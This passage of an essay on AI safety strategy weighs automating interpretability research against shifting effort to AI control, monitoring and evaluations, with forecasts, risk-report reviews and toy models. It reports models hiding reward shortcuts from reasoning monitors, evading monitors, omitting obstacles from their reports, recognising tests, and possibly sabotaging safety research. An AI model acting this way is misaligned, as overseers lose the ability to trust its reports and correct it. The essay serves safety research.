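| Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 | 9.12 | 5.25 |
| Training data | 6.22 | 6.00 | 3.88 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | 7.38 | 4.38 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 3.62 | 7.62 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.38 | 8.12 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 3.88 | 7.88 |
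| Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 | 7.50 | 2.12 |
| Supervising AI on work that people can't easily check | 4.76 | 3.88 | 6.75 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.38 | 10.00 |

The five capabilities fields average 6.45 and the five safety fields 5.21. Interpretability ranks seventh of the ten, ahead of only one capabilities field, pretraining algorithms. Interpretability's main advantage is that it needs less compute. Without that factor, it would score about 4.6 and the capabilities fields would average about 7.3. The advantage could shrink as interpretability moves to compute-heavy methods, such as training natural language autoencoders for frontier models.

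The scores are one person's rough judgements after about a week of thought, and they are sensitive to the weights. They also don't account for how well each field can divide its work among many agents. They give an order but no dates, so they can't show whether interpretability would lag by two months or five years. If AI became good at everything almost at once, the order would matter much less.

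Companies also have a stronger economic incentive to automate capabilities research. In the forecast, interpretability scores 3.88 on this incentive, while every capabilities field scores at least 8.75. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, more than the $18,000 Anthropic spent on its whole experiment on supervising a stronger model. The comparison is also hopeful for safety, because if $18,000 can pay for a result like that, a company could fund many such experiments without noticeably slowing its other work.

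Carlsmith takes some comfort that poor feedback slows other research too. Companies want AI that can do science whose results are hard to check, so they will spend heavily on ways to evaluate it, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. But those methods might arrive after AI has automated most capabilities research, when little time is left.

### Errors that people would miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI could produce a great deal of safety research and still leave people with a false picture of the risk. The argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

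In one plan, each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If people approve the model, it helps assess its successor, so an early mistake can let an unsafe model help assess later ones. Even if each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60%.

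Such an assessment requires judgements that people often get wrong and can't easily check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to decide how much they can learn about it from proxies, such as models with planted flaws, and no test within the experiment can settle that question.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. If developers train a model to produce research that reviewers approve, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Later, AI might justify its conclusions with arguments that nobody can follow. Reviewers with thousands of papers to read will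 also check each one less carefully.

Many of the errors could also have a common cause. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so their studies may all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study would always clear a harmless model, and would clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the studies fail independently, the chance that the model is scheming falls to less than two in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on an assumption that prevents them from detecting scheming, the chance that the model is scheming is still about 2.4%, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not reduce it.

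Science usually recovers from errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error if it leads to the release of a dangerous model. Sabotage by an AI would add to the problem, and interpretability is an obvious target, since a deceptive AI would be helping to build the tool meant to expose it.

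Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure how often these shared errors occur, but do not measure it themselves. In one such experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Their argument is much stronger against using AI to certify that a model is safe than against using it to look for faults, because people can test a reported fault by intervening in the model but have no comparable test for a report of no faults.

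### A head start for safety research

Companies could let safety researchers use each new model first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that companies spend a month using the model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities, and that they commit to reserving a share of computing for automated safety work. In the break-even example, keeping AI away from capabilities research for an extra month would cut the speed-up that interpretability needs from 7 times to 6.7 times, and six months would cut it to 5.6 times. A month would be too short to change the outcome unless interpretability was already close to succeeding. The company would have to keep its capabilities researchers away from a model that could help them catch up with rivals.

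A delay achieves more once AI can do useful safety work. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet disempower humanity, given the safeguards around it. If AI makes interpretability research four times as fast, a year's delay in the sweet spot yields four years of work at today's speed, while a year's delay before AI can help yields one. If the ability to slow down is limited, this favours saving it for the sweet spot. But waiting is dangerous, because a company that races to the sweet spot may not slow down when it gets there. Carlsmith also accepts that practising restraint early could make it easier later.

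### Preparing the work

Researchers can make interpretability easier to automate without waiting for better AI. The field is young, so AI has few examples of good research to learn from and few experts to correct it. Carlsmith also warns that automation takes tedious, task-specific work, such as building the right software around a model, and that alignment research could fall behind simply because nobody did that work.

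Much of the preparation for AI research labour is straightforward. Researchers can build pipelines now and plug each new model into them. They can publish notes on failed experiments, which papers usually leave out, and record how they chose between competing ideas. They can also write detailed research proposals, so that an AI that is good at running experiments but poor at choosing them has worthwhile ones to run. Some of these tools would also speed up capabilities research, so the preparation most specific to interpretability is the safest to share.

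Preparation takes time away from research. In the break-even example, researchers who spent the whole first year preparing would still have all eight years of work left when AI began to help. They would get more done by the deadline than if they had spent that year on research only if preparing raised AI's later speed-up by more than 1x, for example from 3x to more than 4x. Such a gain seems plausible where AI would otherwise lack tools or data, but less so where the obstacle is that nobody can tell good results from bad.

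### Deciding what counts as an explanation

Better feedback would help interpretability most. If interpretability's feedback score rose from 3.88 to 7.5, the average for the capabilities fields, its overall score would rise from 5.53 to about 6.6, slightly above the average overall score for those fields. People can work on this now by deciding what a good explanation has to achieve, so that AI can search for explanations later.

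ARC's standard for its tiny networks, for example, judges an explanation by how well it predicts a network's accuracy. An AI could propose thousands of explanations and receive a score for each. A persuasive but false explanation would usually predict the wrong accuracy, and repeating the test on many networks would catch most of those that were right by luck. The score doesn't depend on a reviewer's approval, so this method avoids much of the pressure towards errors that reviewers overlook.

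A bad standard would do more damage once AI began to search, because thousands of agents would exploit its flaws. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when AI also writes the standards, since a flaw in one standard would spread to all the research that relied on it. People therefore have good reason to write the standards themselves and to test a proposed standard on models whose faults they already know.

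The risk that a model will deceive its developer is much harder to define than accuracy on a simple task. Researchers would have to turn that risk into something they can predict from an explanation and check by experiment, such as how often the model will hide a mistake in a situation nobody has tried. AI can suggest candidates, but researchers have no set of correct answers for training it to choose between them. Defining the risk is also slow, conceptual work that is hard to divide among extra staff, so researchers who put it off until AI is ready to search for explanations may spend most of their remaining time on it.

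## The case for moving effort to control and evaluations

A company can reduce the risk from an AI model without being able to explain how the model works. AI control uses safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned, such as monitoring its actions and limiting its access. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Companies can use both on today's models, which is a great advantage if the deadline is only a year or two away. Whether researchers and money should move from interpretability to control and evaluations depends on how well these methods protect people now and how long that protection will last.

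Evaluators already study models that nobody can explain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

Control and evaluation work can go wrong, but people can often fix the mistakes quickly. When Anthropic first searched transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for real break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 and overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a break-in from January. It then widened the search to hundreds of millions of transcripts.

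### A plan that assumes no breakthroughs

In his 2025 post *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. He thinks the company must at least secure the model's weights, so that neither a thief nor the model itself can copy them out, and make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research dramatically isn't scheming successfully against its users.

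Without breakthroughs, the company has to work with better versions of the tools it already has. If a model's written reasoning is readable and reflects the real reasons for its actions, the main defence is to monitor the reasoning and the actions closely. Otherwise, it is control that doesn't depend on written reasoning. In each case, the other method serves as a backup. Hobbhahn would accept a cost of up to twice as much to run a model if that kept its reasoning readable, or up to five times as much where the stakes are high.

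Hobbhahn also thought that nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work, and wanted every AI company to have a full team building monitors. This neglect is a good reason to move researchers to monitoring, because a few more people usually achieve more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one.

Assuming no breakthroughs makes sense for a company choosing its safeguards, since it can't rely on discoveries nobody has made, but it makes less sense for a funder, whose money affects whether those discoveries happen. Hobbhahn's plan also ends when AI can replace top researchers, and Hobbhahn expects those AIs to make much faster progress on alignment afterwards. They would have less to build on if everyone had left interpretability by then.

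### What the sceptics argued in 2023

The argument for moving effort is older than the current short deadlines. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and found nearly all of them unconvincing. Segerie mainly wanted more work on governance and coordination, arguing that dangerous AI might arrive soon and that most safety funding went to technical research. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, largely because of sparse autoencoders (the method that disappointed DeepMind's team in 2025), but stood by the post's priorities.

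One critic replied to Segerie that detecting deception would be even harder without interpretability, because a model need not write its deception down in a form people can read. The critic also expected good safety evaluations to need interpretability. Both points look stronger now that there is evidence that models can reason silently and recognise tests.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, includes a more technical argument about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to cover. Researchers can replace part of a model with whatever their explanation predicts that part will do, and measure how much performance survives. On this measure, small, harmless models already achieve most of the performance of large ones. One participant roughly estimated that using an explanation that covered less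 than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that covered 90% could therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

Explanations at the time fell far short of that. The best account Nanda could offer of a single component covered 77% of its effect, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version. The counterargument was that GPT-4 is probably not 1% better at everything, and that if it is much better in a few crucial places, researchers might explain those places without explaining the rest. The sceptics doubted that anyone could isolate those places, because a hard task draws on much of the network.

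The sceptics also thought that interpretability would struggle to rule out deception even if it improved greatly, because a complete description of a model might be a huge program whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees. One doubted that it would ever reduce their estimated odds that a model was deceptive by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would still be valuable, since it would lower a 20% chance of deception to about 2.4%. The greater difficulty is that no existing method comes close to providing evidence that strong.

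The most sceptical participants in the dialogue still called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources, and accepted subsidising it for a while even if other work gave better returns. In exchange, they wanted researchers to try simpler methods on the same problems and compare the results. Nanda's team later adopted much of this advice, as Nanda explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

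### Safe because they are limited

If control and evaluations are to replace interpretability, they have to keep working as models improve. Much of the current evidence that models are safe concerns what they can't do. In August 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. METR's reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

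The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

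A safety argument that depends on models lacking certain capabilities no longer holds once they gain them. The review covered models from July. If the length of the tasks models can complete has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it has grown by a factor of about two and a half since then.

This support has been weakening for more than a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, the newest model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's judgement then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment was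 up from "very low". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the break-ins had made the company less certain.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively accepts Anthropic's low rating for misalignment in its newest model, but objects to the company's decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automating research.

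Control is supposed to take over when a model is capable enough to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the company's safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe if the company knows about the misalignment, or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to work if a model is severely misaligned in general and nobody has noticed, which is the situation control most needs to handle. It also acknowledges that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

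Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the model or only taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Moving money to evaluations would therefore fund some methods that work today and a good deal of research that, like interpretability, might finish too late.

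### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Monitoring depends on the lucky fact that today's models do much of their reasoning in readable text. Several developers have reported signs that this is changing, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 solving problems without writing out its reasoning and GPT-6 Astra reasoning in ways that are harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), that model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

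Training can also make written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning could not have caught these unmentioned shortcuts. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed ones would have thought the model was improving.

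Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have put similar pressure on their models' reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, discusses how extensively Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading.

Developers can avoid this second problem by not applying penalties to the reasoning, and if they are careful, they lose little by doing so. Silent reasoning is harder to prevent because it develops as models become more capable. A company could make its models write more out, as Hobbhahn proposes, but a model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to write down the steps. Competitors that skipped the extra writing would also gain an advantage.

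Some lapses have simple fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Researchers should try simple fixes like this first, though they are unlikely to work on a model that leaves something out in order to deceive.

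### Models that recognise the test

Evaluations face a similar problem when a model knows it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models, and Anthropic found the same in Claude Mythos 5.2. The forum user cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures come from a white-box method in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and an AI judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

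| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that information, the same audit result could fit very different rates of misconduct. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 1% of all transcripts, and every case was among the 57% that scored below 6. If misconduct would have been equally common in the other 43% without awareness, the true rate would be about 1.8%. If the model would have misbehaved in all of that 43%, the true rate would be 44%.

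Steering can narrow this range, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its rate of misconduct rose from 0% to about 8%. More realistic tests would also help, and they don't require access to the model's internals. But if a model recognises tests without saying so, a developer can't tell from its behaviour whether a test is realistic enough.

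### A second deadline

Black-box methods therefore also have a deadline, because they fail once models hide too much for them to catch. Monitoring already exists but must still be effective when dangerous models arrive, while interpretability must be developed before then.

The exponential model used earlier for interpretability can describe this as well. If monitoring of written reasoning lasts M years on average and the deadline is D years away on average, the chance that monitoring still works when the deadline arrives is

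M ÷ (M + D)

The table assumes that monitoring lasts three years on average, that reliable interpretability takes 7.5 years on average, and that the dates are independent.

| What works when the deadline arrives | Deadline averages 3 years | Deadline averages 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 50% | 23% |
| The same monitoring, if white-box tools double its life | 67% | 38% |
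| Reliable interpretability | 29% | 57% |
| Unextended monitoring, interpretability or both | 70% | 75% |

A later deadline helps interpretability but hurts monitoring, so someone who expects slow AI progress has less reason to rely on black-box methods. With a deadline three years away on average, adding interpretability to monitoring raises the chance that at least one of them works from 50% to 70% (last row), even though interpretability alone would probably be late.

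The three-year lifetime is a guess, and monitoring will probably weaken gradually. How long it lasts also depends on companies, which can protect readable reasoning or train it away. If the same AI progress brings both the danger and silent reasoning, monitoring might fail when people need it most, and the 50% figure would be too high.

### How much interpretability a probe needs

Very little interpretability may be enough to keep monitoring useful for longer. Probes read activations, so they can still work when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. *What's the short timeline plan?* suggests that a company could run thousands of probes at once at almost no extra cost.

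The evidence for simple methods is fairly good. DeepMind's ordinary probes beat those built on sparse autoencoders, and the best direction for steering Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of short texts. Even in 2023, participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* agreed that a probe for deception was the obvious first thing to try. These results weaken the argument that society needs to fully understand how models think to keep monitoring them.

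But a probe needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody has a collection of advanced models known to be plotting against their developers, so researchers have to build their own. The 2023 dialogue describes the resulting dilemma. If the builders may use only simple training methods, the deception may be easier to find than the real thing. If they may do anything, including training against the detector, they can probably break a detector that would have caught a real schemer. A good score on such models is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would perform on a real schemer.

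More detailed interpretability could show whether a probe has detected a plan or merely a topic. Researchers would trace how the activations behind the probe's warning affect the model's later choices, and then change those activations. A participant in the dialogue accepted that studying connections in this way could improve on a probe, but only if researchers actually did it. This supports keeping a group that can build and test white-box monitors, and perhaps some circuit research that improves those tests. It gives much less support to a ten-year programme of complete reverse-engineering, which has to be justified by its own chance of a large payoff.

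### Checks with different blind spots

A white-box method can be worth adding even if it is clearly worse than the black-box methods a company already uses. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20 of every 100 cases of misconduct. In 15 of those 20, the model wrote nothing about what it was doing, and in the other five the monitor misread the text.

A second monitor that also reads the text can help only with the five cases the model writes about. If it catches four, the two monitors still miss 16 cases. A probe that catches half of all misconduct, whether or not the model writes about it, would catch about ten of the 20. The company should therefore add the probe, even though it is a far worse detector on its own than the second monitor.

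The advantage grows as models write down less of their reasoning. If 36 of every 100 cases did not show up in the model's written reasoning, text monitors would miss at least those 36, however many monitors were used, but the same probe would catch about half of them. Hobbhahn wants companies to choose safeguards this way, with strong evidence that their failures are uncorrelated, or even that one safeguard works best where another fails.

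Companies would have to test for this, since two methods with different designs can still share a weakness. A model that recognises tests could behave well throughout an evaluation, leaving the probe nothing to detect. A probe trained on cases that a text monitor had flagged could also miss the kinds of cases the monitor misses. Researchers could check by running both methods on the same planted faults and counting how many each one misses, which takes little extra work once the faulty models exist.

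### Dividing a team of ten

Suppose ten researchers all work on interpretability, and a funder can move any number of them to control and evaluations. The deadline is either two or ten years away. Let n be the number working on control and evaluations and m the number who stay. They reduce the chance of catastrophe by the following percentage points:

near deadline: 3√n + 0.5√m

distant deadline: √n + 2√m

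The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four people achieve only twice as much as one. Control and evaluations help most with the near deadline, when interpretability can contribute little beyond probes. By the distant deadline, models have become better at hiding and interpretability has had time to improve. Suppose also that interpretability needs at least three people to keep its tools working on new models, and that a smaller group achieves nothing.

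| Chance of the near deadline | Everyone stays | Everyone moves | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.4 points | 4.4 points | 7.0 points (4 move, 6 stay) |
| 40% | 4.4 points | 5.7 points | 7.2 points (6 move, 4 stay) |
| 60% | 3.5 points | 7.0 points | 7.7 points (7 move, 3 stay) |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 8.9 points | 8.5 points (7 move, 3 stay) |

With a 60% chance of the near deadline, a team of any given size is twice as valuable working on control and evaluations as on interpretability. The funder should still keep three people on interpretability, because the last three to move would add only about 1.1 points to control and evaluations, compared with the 1.9 they produce by staying. Moving everyone becomes the best choice when the chance of the near deadline exceeds about 81%.

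The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on two assumptions, diminishing returns and the three-person minimum. If returns didn't diminish, the funder should put everyone on whichever work is more valuable on average. The minimum matters because without it, leaving one researcher on interpretability would be worthwhile even if the near deadline were almost certain. A funder who wants to move everyone should therefore have good reason to think that a small interpretability group would achieve almost nothing, or that the distant deadline is very unlikely.

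A single team also has to consider what everyone else is doing, which the example leaves out by treating the ten as the whole field. The people who remain in long-term interpretability become more valuable if several large groups have already left, as DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams largely have, while a new recruit adds less to monitoring work if hundreds of people are already building monitors.

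### Who should move

Changing fields takes time, and the short deadlines that make control attractive also leave less time to make up for the delay. Suppose each researcher who moves spends six months learning the new work and achieves nothing in that time. That is a quarter of the time before the near deadline but only a twentieth of the time before the distant one. In the example, moving everyone would then be best only if the chance of the near deadline exceeded about 86%. If retraining took a year, the threshold would be about 93%.

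Some researchers can switch much more easily than others. An interpretability researcher who trains probes can join a monitoring team with little retraining, since the work is nearly the same. Someone who has spent five years on the mathematics of superposition might need much longer, and would no longer be using knowledge that few others have. Funders can also change the balance without moving anyone, by hiring new people into control and evaluations while keeping interpretability teams about the same size.

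The best person to move may not be the one who would be best at the new work, because the interpretability work they would give up matters too. Suppose one researcher could produce four units of interpretability or three of control in a year, and another could produce one unit of interpretability or two of control. The first is better at both, but moving them would lose four units of interpretability to gain three of control, while moving the second would lose only one to gain two. If a company needs one person in each field, the second should move.

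Leaving interpretability may also be hard to reverse. Monitoring teams can usually hire and train engineers within months, but an interpretability programme whose staff have moved elsewhere may lose its tools, its unpublished lessons and several years of work that had to be done in sequence. If forecasts later shifted towards a more distant deadline, a company that had kept three of its ten people on interpretability could expand the group, while one that had moved all ten would have to rebuild it first.
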